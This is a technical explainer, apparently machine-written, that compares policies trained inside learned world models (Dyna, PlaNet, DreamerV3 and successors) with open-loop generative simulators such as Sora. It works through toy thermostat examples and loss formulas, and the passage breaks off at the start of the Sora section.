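# Learned world models for planning: training policies in imagination compared with open-loop generative simulators

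## What it means to close the loop between a model and a policy

A world model is a learned model, now usually a neural network, that predicts what an environment will do next, such as the next image from a camera, the next position of a robot arm, or the temperature of a room in an hour. It is action-conditioned if each prediction depends on the action supplied at that step. People use these models in two ways. In one, an agent practises inside the model and improves its behaviour with little or no contact with the real environment. In the other, the model only produces trajectories, such as video clips. The predictions can be equally convincing in both cases, but only the first use has an agent that chooses actions in response to them and learns to choose better.

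Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026) that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use "world model" narrowly, to mean a learned function that predicts the next state together with one that predicts the reward. The wider AI literature applies the term to general-purpose simulators of many kinds, including some in which no agent has ever acted.

### States, rewards and returns

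The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make good sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard picture, in which the agent keeps an internal state, a policy maps that state to an action, and the environment returns an observation that the agent uses to update its state.

A heated room is a simple example. The room loses 1 degree an hour, and the heater adds 3 degrees in each hour it runs, for a net gain of 2. The state is the temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the policy is the thermostat's rule. The existing thermostat runs the heater whenever the room is at 18 degrees or below. Starting from 20, the hourly temperatures are 19, 18, 20, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

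A reward is a number that scores a single step. Suppose the thermostat loses one point for each degree the temperature is away from 20 at the end of an hour, and another point for each hour of heating. The existing rule then earns −1, −2 and −1 in each three-hour cycle, a total of −4. A rule that starts heating at 19 would score better with the same amount of heating. Its temperatures would be 19, 21 and 20, and its rewards would be −1, −2 and 0, a total of −3 per cycle.

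The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with the discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the return to be expected from that state if the agent follows the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a room at 20 degrees has a value of about −13.3 under the existing rule and −10.3 under the better one. Many agents include a second network, the critic, that estimates such values. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return.

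A learned dynamics model stands in for the environment by predicting the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. When observations are large, such as images, many models predict a latent state, which is a compact learned summary of the situation.

Learning from simulated experience goes back to Dyna, which Sutton described in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna alternates between real and hypothetical steps. In both, the policy picks an action, the world or a learned model of it returns a next state and a reward, and the same update adjusts the policy and its value estimates. Real steps also correct the model. Sutton tried this on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without simulation, each early trip added a single step to the learned route. With 100 simulated steps for every real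 one, the system was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. The abstract of a follow-up, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, acknowledges that the learned models would be "ofttimes incorrect". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, pairs Dyna with a second origin from the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to improve a controller by passing gradients back through a network that predicts its future inputs. According to Rawat, much of the later work keeps Dyna's outer loop but uses a different kind of model.

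### Three loops

That outer loop contains three smaller loops that systems can close separately. The literature has no settled names for them, so the comparisons below use "acting loop", "learning loop" and "data loop".

In the acting loop, the policy reads a predicted state and chooses an action, and the model uses that action to predict the next state, which the policy then reads. In the room example, the model predicts 19 degrees, the better rule switches the heater on, the model predicts 21, and the rule switches the heater off. The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for simulated ones, though many authors use the words interchangeably.

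The learning loop feeds the outcomes of imagined rollouts back to the policy. The predicted rewards in a rollout are added up to give an imagined return. Rollouts are finite, so a critic's value estimate usually stands in for the rewards after the last step. Training then changes the policy to raise the imagined return.

In the data loop, the updated policy acts in the real environment, and the model's next round of training includes recordings of what happened.

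A text-to-video model closes none of the three loops (acting, learning and data). Running a trained policy inside a model to evaluate it closes only the acting loop. Training a policy inside a model learned from a fixed dataset closes the acting and learning loops but leaves the data loop open, while Dyna closes all three.

### What "open-loop" can mean

For training a policy, an imagined rollout is closed-loop because the policy reacts to every predicted state. The rollout could also be called open-loop because it receives no real observations after its starting point, but that usage is confusing.

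Under Murphy's definition, which is the more useful one, a plan is open-loop if the agent fixes its later actions without knowing which states it will be in when it takes them. In his example, planning this way reduces the reward by a third. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first gives a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. If the agent fixes both moves beforehand, going up first has an expected reward of only 15, so the best plan is to go down first and collect 20. An agent that observes its state before choosing the second move can go up first and collect 30 every time.

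Open-loop generation works the same way, with a model in place of the world. Someone supplies a script of actions (heater on at two o'clock, off at three, on at five), and the model predicts the temperatures that follow. The model may be action-conditioned and may take its own earlier predictions as input, but the predictions don't change the scripted actions.

Open-loop evaluation scores a model or a policy against recordings that don't change in response to its output. For a policy, this can be badly misleading. In the recorded cycle of 20, 19 and 18 degrees, the old thermostat chose off, off and on. The better rule would choose off, on and on, which agrees with the recordings in two hours out of three. A broken thermostat that never heats would choose off every time and agree just as often. Both get the same score because the recorded temperatures don't show how cold the room would get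 with the broken thermostat in control.

Control engineers also use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to describe how a system responds. A room's open-loop response is how its temperature changes when someone sets the heater without regard to the room's temperature, while its closed-loop response is how the temperature changes when a thermostat controls the heater.

### Training in advance and planning on the spot

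An agent can also use a model without training a policy in it. In *decision-time planning*, the agent simulates candidate actions just before acting and executes the best. Suppose the room is at 19 degrees and the thermostat plans two hours ahead. Of its four possible plans, heating and then stopping scores −2, waiting and then heating −3, doing nothing −5, and heating twice −6. The thermostat switches the heater on, waits an hour, measures the temperature, and plans again from scratch.

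Each of those four plans is open-loop in Murphy's sense. The agent as a whole is closed-loop with the real room, since it takes a new measurement every hour, and Murphy notes that this replanning reduces the harm from planning without feedback. But the learning loop stays open, because nothing the thermostat computes in one hour improves any rule for the next.

An agent can also plan before it has to act, using the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning. Acting then takes one pass through the policy, while planning on the spot can take much more computation. With two possible actions an hour, there are about 16.8 million possible plans for the next 24 hours, so practical planners sample promising sequences or prune the search tree instead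 of checking every plan. Planning on the spot fits the choice to the present situation, whereas a policy trained in advance has to generalise to whatever situation it meets.

Neither background planning nor decision-time planning is always better. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two on tasks that demand fast responses and found that background planning did better in the classical versions of both methods, while modern decision-time planners did as well as background planners or better. The choice does not depend much on the model, either. Dreamer, the best-known family of agents that train a policy in imagination, grew out of PlaNet, which used its world model to plan at decision time. Some systems do both. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, searches through its learned model before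 each move and trains its policy to imitate the search results.

### Three uses of the same recordings

Now suppose the only available data is a long recording of the room under its old thermostat. In each recorded hour, the room either starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and falls to 19, starts at 19 with the heater off and falls to 18, or starts at 18 with the heater on and rises to 20. The recording has no hours with the heater off at 18 degrees or on at 19 or 20.

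At least two models fit every recorded hour with zero error. The correct one has the room losing 1 degree an hour and the heater adding 3 when it is on. The other ignores the heater and predicts that a room at 18 degrees or below warms by 2 degrees while a warmer room cools by 1. More recordings of the old thermostat won't show which model is correct.

The wrong model's error doesn't matter if the model is only used to sample likely temperature curves. Starting from 20, it produces 19, 18, 20, exactly as the real room would with its usual thermostat.

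If the task is to predict temperatures under a fixed heater schedule, whether the two models agree depends on the schedule. Both are right for a schedule copied from a recorded day. If the heater is off for six hours, the correct model predicts that the temperature will fall to 14 degrees, while the other predicts that it will end at 20. Still, whoever writes the schedule can keep it close to the recorded data.

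Improving the thermostat inside the model is different, because a better rule has to do something the old one did not. The imagined returns over twelve hours, starting from 20 degrees and without discounting, are as follows.

| Rule | Correct model (and real room) | Model that ignores the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Heat at 19 or below | −12 | −20 |
| Heat at 18 or below (as recorded) | −16 | −16 |
| Never heat | −78 | −12 |

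The wrong model reverses the order. It is exact for the recorded rule, but it ranks the best rule last and switching the heater off permanently first. The imagined return of −12 does not reveal the error, because the best rule would get the same return in reality. A decision-time planner with this model would also leave the heater off, because every hour it would measure a falling temperature and predict that the room was about to warm up by itself. Of the three uses, then, only policy improvement inherently requires correct predictions for behaviour absent from the recordings.

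In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of model on data from three connected zones of a real building and tested them on more than 750 three-day stretches. In this open-loop test, the models received the actual heating and weather data and predicted temperatures 288 steps ahead. A standard recurrent network had an average error of 1.27 degrees, against 1.79 for a simple linear model based on physics. The researchers then gave the network three versions of the same period, with one zone heated, cooled or left alone. The predicted temperatures were almost the same in all three, and sometimes slightly lower with heating than with cooling. Adding a training penalty for responses in the wrong direction barely helped.

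Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the network had learned the building's closed-loop response instead of its open-loop one. Various controllers had run the building during data collection, but all of them aimed at a comfortable temperature and so reacted to the weather in similar ways, which made it possible to predict the temperature from the weather alone. The large east-facing windows probably contributed by making the sun unusually important. The researchers did not test this explanation by collecting data under a different kind of controller. To remedy the problem, they built the direction of the heater's effect into the network's structure, which also reduced the error, to 1.17 degrees for the best version.

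Ordinary accuracy scores would not have exposed the problem. Exposing it requires running the model on inputs that nobody recorded, as *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) did by removing half or all of a heating sequence. No measurements exist to score those predictions against, so the study could check only that they moved in a sensible direction and resembled those of a simple physical model.

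The data loop provides the missing measurement. The never-heat rule runs in the real room until the temperature reaches 18. The wrong model predicts 20 for the next hour, but the thermometer reads 17, and that one reading is enough to rule the model out.

Some errors are harder to correct. A third model might be right about cold rooms but wrongly predict that the heater has no effect above 18 degrees. Under that model, heating at 19 is wasteful, so the old rule scores better than both alternatives. The thermostat keeps the old rule, the new recordings resemble the old ones, and the error is never corrected. Rawat describes an equivalent trap in economics, where a learner whose models are all somewhat wrong can settle on a bad model and a poor policy that its own data never contradict.

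In 1990, Sutton tested three Dyna systems in a maze. After 3,000 steps, he opened a shortcut while leaving the familiar long route intact. Only the system with a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The bonus slightly lowered that system's rate of reward before the shortcut opened.

Murphy reports a proof that if a model is accurate on the states its policy visits, and no other policy scores much better inside the model, then the policy's shortfall in the real environment has an upper bound. But the bound also depends on how far the states that the *best* policy would visit in the model differ from those it would visit in reality. For the thermostat, keeping that difference small requires a model that correctly predicts what happens when the heater runs at 19 degrees, and the old rule never runs it at that temperature.

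## DreamerV3: learning a policy inside a latent dynamics model

DreamerV3 trains a policy inside a learned latent model while the policy acts in the environment and collects new data for learning. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published a revised account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in *Nature* (2025).

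### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

DreamerV3 descends from PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet planned at decision time, using a world model but no policy network or critic. Before each action, it ran a search called the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences at random, adds up the rewards the model predicts for each, and then samples again close to the sequences that scored best. After several rounds, PlaNet took the first action of the averaged plan, received a new image, and started the search again. On simulated control tasks, it outperformed A3C, an algorithm that learns without a model, while using about 200 times less interaction with the environment.

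The first Dreamer, described in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), kept this kind of world model but trained a policy in it. An imagined return depends on the predicted rewards, which depend on the imagined states, which depend on the actions. Neural networks compute every step, so Dreamer could backpropagate through them to find how a small change in an action would affect the return, and it used these gradients to update its policy. A critic accounted for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. Across 20 control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million environment steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The best agent without a model, D4PG, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. Dreamer and PlaNet learned the same kind of world model, so most of the gap between them probably comes from how they used it.

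In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced continuous latent variables with categorical ones, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. They also tried a second way of training the policy, the Reinforce estimator, which makes an action more likely if its imagined outcome was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Reinforce doesn't need gradients through the dynamics. It worked much better on Atari games, while gradients through the dynamics worked much better on continuous control. With Reinforce, DreamerV2 became the first agent to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model.

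DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both kinds of task. Most of its other changes are meant to let one set of hyperparameters (settings that researchers usually tune by hand for each problem) work everywhere.

### The recurrent state-space model

The world model in all these agents is a recurrent state-space model. It describes each moment with a running memory, $h_t$, which the network computes deterministically, and a random sample, $z_t$, which represents what is particular to that moment. Together they form the model state, $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$, which is the only input to the policy and the critic. In the formulas below, $x_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ is the action.

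| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory after each action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Describes the moment using the observation |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts that description without the observation |
| Reward head | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the reward |
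| Continuation head | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0) |
| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Reconstructs the observation |

Suppose someone sometimes leaves a window open in the heated room. The memory $h_t$ holds the recent temperatures and heater settings, and the dynamics predictor might give a 90% chance that the thermometer will show 19 degrees and a 10% chance that it will show 16. The encoder has the actual reading, so if the thermometer shows 16, it puts nearly all its probability on that case. The sequence model passes this information on, so later predictions account for the open window.

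The whole model is action-conditioned only because the sequence model takes the action as input. The encoder also depends on the memory. Oh points out that an earlier design encoded each image in isolation, so its latent description could not use anything the agent had seen before.

In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues explain why they split the model's state into a deterministic part and a random part. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble retaining information for long, because the information has to survive a new random draw at every step. PlaNet needed both parts to plan well.

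The decoder only provides a training signal and is not used during imagination. Leaving it out of the rollouts reduces the computation they need, so DreamerV2 could run 2,500 of them in parallel on a single GPU.

### Three losses

When the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder computes $z_t$ using the current observation. During imagination there is no observation, so the dynamics predictor supplies $z_t$ instead. If the two produced different kinds of states, a policy trained on predicted states would receive unfamiliar inputs in the real environment. The reward head would have the opposite problem, because it is trained on encoded states, where real rewards are available, and then has to score predicted ones. Training therefore has to make the dynamics predictor's output agree with the encoder's.

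At each time step of a replayed sequence, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss is low when the heads give high probability to what really happened:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The dynamics and representation losses both measure the disagreement between the encoder and the dynamics predictor:

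$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first. If the encoder gives two categories probabilities of 90% and 10% and the predictor gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the predictor instead gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76 nats.

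The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the term in brackets is treated as a constant. The two losses always have the same numerical value, but they change different parts of the network. The dynamics loss holds the encoder's output fixed and moves the prediction towards it. The representation loss holds the prediction fixed and moves the encoder's output towards it, which discourages the encoder from recording unpredictable details. The representation loss has one tenth the weight because the predictor is poor early in training, and an encoder that adapted to it too readily would discard useful information. DreamerV2 also weighted the two losses unequally, but by less, with 0.8 for the dynamics loss and 0.2 for the representation loss.

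The encoder could also lower these losses by producing a description that never changes, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The "max(1, …)" in both formulas, known as free bits, removes much of the benefit of doing this. Once the disagreement falls below one nat, the two losses have no gradient, so training concentrates on the prediction loss. Earlier versions needed a different weight on the representation loss for each type of environment. The weight had to be high for detailed 3D scenes, to simplify the description, and low for plain games in which a single pixel can matter. According to Hafner and colleagues, free bits combined with a small fixed weight made that tuning unnecessary.

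The last safeguard is a 1% uniform mixture, in which the encoder's and predictor's distributions each come 99% from the network, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over all categories. Without it, the loss would be infinite if the predictor gave zero probability to the category the encoder picked. The default model has 200 million parameters and 64 categories per latent variable, so no category's probability can fall below about 0.016%, and a single variable can add at most about 8.8 nats to the divergence. The team had seen these losses spike in earlier experiments.

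All of this trains the predictor one step at a time, from a memory that real observations have kept up to date. An imagined rollout chains many such steps together with no corrections. PlaNet's creators worried about this and devised an extra loss for predictions several steps ahead. It helped several of the models they tested, but the final PlaNet agent did not need it, and DreamerV3's loss has no such term. (The MBPO case below deals with how errors grow along a rollout.)

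### One training cycle

DreamerV3 begins each cycle by drawing 16 sequences of 64 steps (1,024 steps in total) from a replay buffer that holds up to 5 million recorded time steps. The encoder processes the real observations, the heads make their predictions, and the three losses update the world model.

Imagination starts from the model states that this pass produced, so every rollout begins in a situation the agent has really been in. At each imagined step, the policy samples an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor samples the next $z$, and the heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The paper's text gives a horizon of 16, but the table of settings lists 15. The two agree if the 16 states are one real starting state and 15 imagined ones.

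On Atari, DreamerV3 makes one update for every 32 decisions in the real game. If rollouts start from all 1,024 replayed states, as they did in the first Dreamer, the policy trains on about 480 imagined steps per real decision.

#### Lambda-returns

Each rollout now has to yield a score for every state along it. One option is to take a single predicted reward and let the critic's value estimate stand for everything after it. This relies heavily on the critic. Adding up all the predicted rewards to the end of the rollout, and using the critic only there, relies more heavily on the world model. The lambda-return is a weighted blend of these options and everything in between:

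$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step that starts in state $t$, $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value for the state where that step ends, and the last state has a value but no reward. DreamerV3 sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.997 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, a value that gives more weight to the long sums.

Both DreamerV3 papers print $v_t$ inside the brackets instead of $v_{t+1}$, which would count step $t$'s reward twice under the convention used here. This is almost certainly a notation slip, because the DreamerV2 paper uses the next state's value, and so does *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) when it restates DreamerV3's formula.

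The better thermostat rule gives a three-step example, in which the room goes from 20 degrees to 19, 21 and back to 20, with rewards of −1, −2 and 0. Suppose that a half-trained critic values a room at 20 degrees at −10, at 19 degrees at −11, and at 21 degrees at −8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, $\lambda = 0.95$, and an episode that never ends, the calculation runs backwards from the last state:

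$$R_3 = v_3 = -10$$

$$R_2 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times (-10) + 0.95 \times (-10)) = -9$$

$$R_1 = -2 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times (-8) + 0.95 \times (-9)) = -10.055$$

$$R_0 = -1 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times (-11) + 0.95 \times (-10.055)) \approx -10.09$$

Now let the reward head make one mistake. It predicts −1.8 instead of −2 for the hour of heating.

| Step | State | Action | $R_t$ with correct rewards | $R_t$ with the heating reward 0.2 too high |
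|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 degrees | off | −9.00 | −9.00 |
| 1 | 19 degrees | on | −10.06 | −9.86 |
| 0 | 20 degrees | off | −10.09 | −9.92 |

The policy learns from the advantage, which is the lambda-return minus the critic's value. For the first action the critic's value is −10. The advantage is −0.09 with correct rewards, so training makes the action slightly less likely, but with the faulty reward it is +0.08 and training makes the action slightly more likely. The faulty reward also makes the critic less accurate. The true value of a room at 20 degrees under this rule is about −10.3, and the faulty target moves the critic's estimate away from that value, while the correct target moves it closer.

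An error in a reward $k$ steps ahead changes the current return by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ times the error. With DreamerV3's settings, $\gamma\lambda$ is about 0.947, so an error in the last of 15 imagined rewards still adds 47% of its size to the return. If all 15 rewards were too high by 0.2, the return would be too high by about 2.1, before counting any error in the critic.

#### Updating the critic and the policy

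The critic trains on these lambda-returns, which are computed partly from its own values. To keep this stable, DreamerV3 adds a loss term that holds the critic close to a slowly moving average of its past versions. It also initializes the output layers of the critic and the reward head to zero, so that random initial weights don't produce large, spurious rewards.

The critic also trains on replayed sequences with their real rewards, at a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones. This is an important protection against reward errors. An uncorrected error of 0.2 at every step for ever would eventually make the critic's values wrong by 0.2 divided by 0.003, or about 67. In the thermostat example, the replayed hour of heating would have its true reward of −2. The protection is partial because the replay targets combine real rewards with value estimates from imagination and, as Morihira and colleagues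 note, the policy itself trains only on imagined rollouts.

The policy, or actor, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right)\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\right]$$

The first term, Reinforce, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. The second is a small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of action, which keeps the policy exploring. In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues describe Reinforce gradients as unbiased but noisy. They are unbiased with respect to the return inside the model, so if the model is wrong, following them optimizes the wrong objective.

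The entropy bonus has a fixed weight, $\eta = 0.0003$, but returns can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Without an adjustment, the bonus would be negligible in a game with scores in the thousands and could dominate in one with a single rare point. DreamerV3 therefore divides the advantage by $S$, a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch. Using percentiles keeps a few outlier episodes from setting the scale. If $S$ is 200, an advantage of 10 becomes 0.05. If $S$ is below 1, the divisor stays at 1, because when rewards are rare the differences between returns may be only noise, and amplifying it would end exploration too early.

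Finally, the policy returns to the real environment, where it samples actions directly, without planning, and the new experience goes into the replay buffer. This experience would tend to correct the faulty heating reward, because a policy trained on that reward would heat more often and add real rewards of −2 to the buffer.

### Symlog and twohot

The same problem of scale affects the world model and the critic. A network that has to predict a reward of 1,000 with an ordinary squared error gets a huge gradient, which can wreck its training. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

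$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

The symlog function turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. When observations are lists of numbers, such as joint angles, DreamerV3 applies symlog to them before passing them to the encoder, and the decoder predicts the transformed values.

The reward head and the critic output probabilities over a fixed set of bins, because a single average can hide uncertainty in rewards and returns. For example, a state might lead to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, which are about 485 million in both directions. The training target is a "twohot" code that splits the weight between the two nearest bins. With bins at 2 and 4, a target of 2.5 becomes 75% on the first and 25% on the second. The prediction is the average of the bin values,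 weighted by their probabilities. The size of the gradient depends only on the probabilities, not on how large the rewards or returns are.

### Over 150 tasks with one configuration

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. It matched or beat most of the specialised algorithms they compared it with, and in every domain it beat PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that they also ran with a single set of hyperparameters. On a suite of 30 maze tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than two strong model-free agents did after a billion steps, although those agents were not designed to learn from limited data.

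"One configuration" means that the learning rates, loss weights and similar settings stayed the same across all 150 tasks, although a new agent trained from scratch on each. In the 2023 version, the replay ratio (how many steps the agent trains on for each step it collects) ranged from 32 on Atari and Minecraft to 1,024 on one set of small diagnostic tasks, to suit each benchmark's budget of experience. That version also used a smaller model for the robot tasks, which reached the same performance faster.

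Averages also hide a good deal of variation. DreamerV3 beat MuZero over the 57 Atari games as a whole, with a fraction of the computing power. But in the game Alien it scored 10,977 against MuZero's 56,835, while in Frostbite it scored 41,888 against 17,087. And imagination costs computation. PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 on the same hardware at a replay ratio of 32, so the saving is in experience. (How large that saving can be is clearest on the Atari benchmark that allows only two hours of play, discussed below.)

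### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known result is in Minecraft, where players explore a randomly generated world of blocks. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced humans about 20 minutes. The agent received a small first-person image, its inventory and a few status readings. In each episode, it earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. Its reward also changed slightly when it lost or regained health.

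All ten DreamerV3 runs in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds in the game without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. The researchers also tuned three other algorithms for Minecraft, and none of them found a diamond.

Finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding them reliably. After the 100 million steps, the 2023 agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Average scores better reflect typical play. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

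The researchers also simplified the game. The agent chose from 25 actions, some of which craft an item in a single step. Blocks broke within a few steps, whereas in the normal game a player has to hold down the mouse button for hundreds of steps. The researchers estimated that an untrained policy would have about a one in $10^{560}$ chance of breaking a single wood block under the normal rules. Every algorithm in the comparison used the same simplifications, so the ranking is still valid, but the result does not carry over to the unmodified game. An earlier system, VPT, obtained diamonds with mouse-and-keyboard actions and normal block-breaking, using human recordings and 720 graphics processors for nine days.

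DreamerV3 trains its policy on a very large number of short imagined rollouts, each starting from a real situation. A rollout lasts 15 steps, or three quarters of a second of play at 20 steps a second, while a human takes 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to reach a diamond. The critic links the rollouts by estimating the rewards that come after each one ends. Those later rewards affect the policy only through this estimate, which discounts a reward 1,000 steps away to about 5% of its full value. The points for intermediate items presumably do much to lead the agent from one stage to the next.

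### Which parts matter most

Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks to find out what its performance depends on. Every technique for stabilising training helped on average, though each mattered only on some tasks. Free bits and the unequal weights on the dynamics and representation losses contributed most, followed by return normalisation and then twohot predictions.

Another experiment tested the signals that shape the latent states. One version blocked the gradients of reward and value prediction from affecting the states, and the other blocked the gradients of reconstruction. Blocking the reconstruction gradients hurt performance far more, whereas most earlier reinforcement learning algorithms rely mainly on rewards and values. This may help explain DreamerV3's efficiency, since the model can learn from every image even when rewards are rare. The researchers suggested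 that such a model might also benefit from pretraining on data without rewards.

The test shows that removing reconstruction without replacing it does harm, but not that the latent states must contain enough information to redraw the image. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested this by replacing DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with one that trains the model to predict a learned numerical summary of the next image. On Crafter, a simple game modelled on Minecraft, their agent scored 16.2%, against a published 14.5% for DreamerV3, a difference small enough to be chance. With neither loss, the score fell to 3.2%. The main Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and on total reward the new agent did somewhat worse, at 9.8 against 11.7. Still, on this game at least, the latent states need a rich source of information that does not depend on the reward, and reconstructing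 pixels is only one way to provide it.

### What later work changed

Researchers building on DreamerV3 have most wanted to replace its reconstruction loss. This loss adds up errors across pixels, so a large background outweighs a small object that the task depends on. Morihira and colleagues dropped the decoder and compared the latent state with the encoder's features for the same image. Their loss trains matching features to correlate and different features to be independent of each other, which prevents every feature from staying constant. They did not change how the policy and critic were trained. Their agent trained 1.59 times faster than DreamerV3 and performed about as well on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It did substantially better on tasks they had altered to make the important objects tiny, such as a reaching task with its target shrunk to a third of the usual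 size.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates the world model further from the task. It compares DreamerV3's decoder with two alternatives, using the same dynamics model, in agents that explore without a task. For evaluation, a reward predictor and a task policy can learn from rewards, but their gradients don't update the world model or the exploration policy.

Other successors changed the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with three variants of the design: DreamerV3, which uses a recurrent network; TWISTER (2025), which uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models; and R2I (2024), which uses a structured state-space model, a type of network meant for long sequences. The variant in *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) stacks several levels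 of latent state. Dreamer 4, a transformer-based successor from Hafner's group, also changes where the experience comes from and is discussed separately below.

The training cycle has changed less. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies it to two-player games with hidden information, where a good policy depends on what the opponent does. *Dream-MPC* (2026) keeps Dreamer's training in imagination and adds planning at decision time, using gradients through the latent model to improve candidate actions. Like PlaNet, the resulting agent plans before it acts, but it also has a policy and a critic already trained in the same model.

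## Sora and Genie 3: models that generate trajectories without choosing actions

DreamerV3 reconstructs images only to shape its latent states, and its policy practises without them. In a generative simulator, the images or signals are the product. Training starts from recorded sequences and makes sequences like them probable. For a recording $x_{1:T}$ with a context $c$, such as a caption or a first frame, a model with parameters $\theta$ minimises

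$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\text{data}}\big[\ln p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid c)\big]$$

or some approximation to it. The ideal result reproduces the distribution of the recordings. If 30% of the basketball shots in the data go in, about 30% of the generated shots go in too. The objective has no term for whether going in is good, so minimising it ranks no throw above another.

### Sora and the claim to simulate the world

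OpenAI announced Sora, a text-to-video model, in February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the method in outline. One network compresses a video into a smaller latent version, which Sora divides into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. Sora is a diffusion model: training mixes the clean patches $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and teaches a transformer to recover the originals. OpenAI did not publish the details, but a standard version of the method uses

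$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_0 - \hat z_\theta(z_k, k, c)\big\|^2$$

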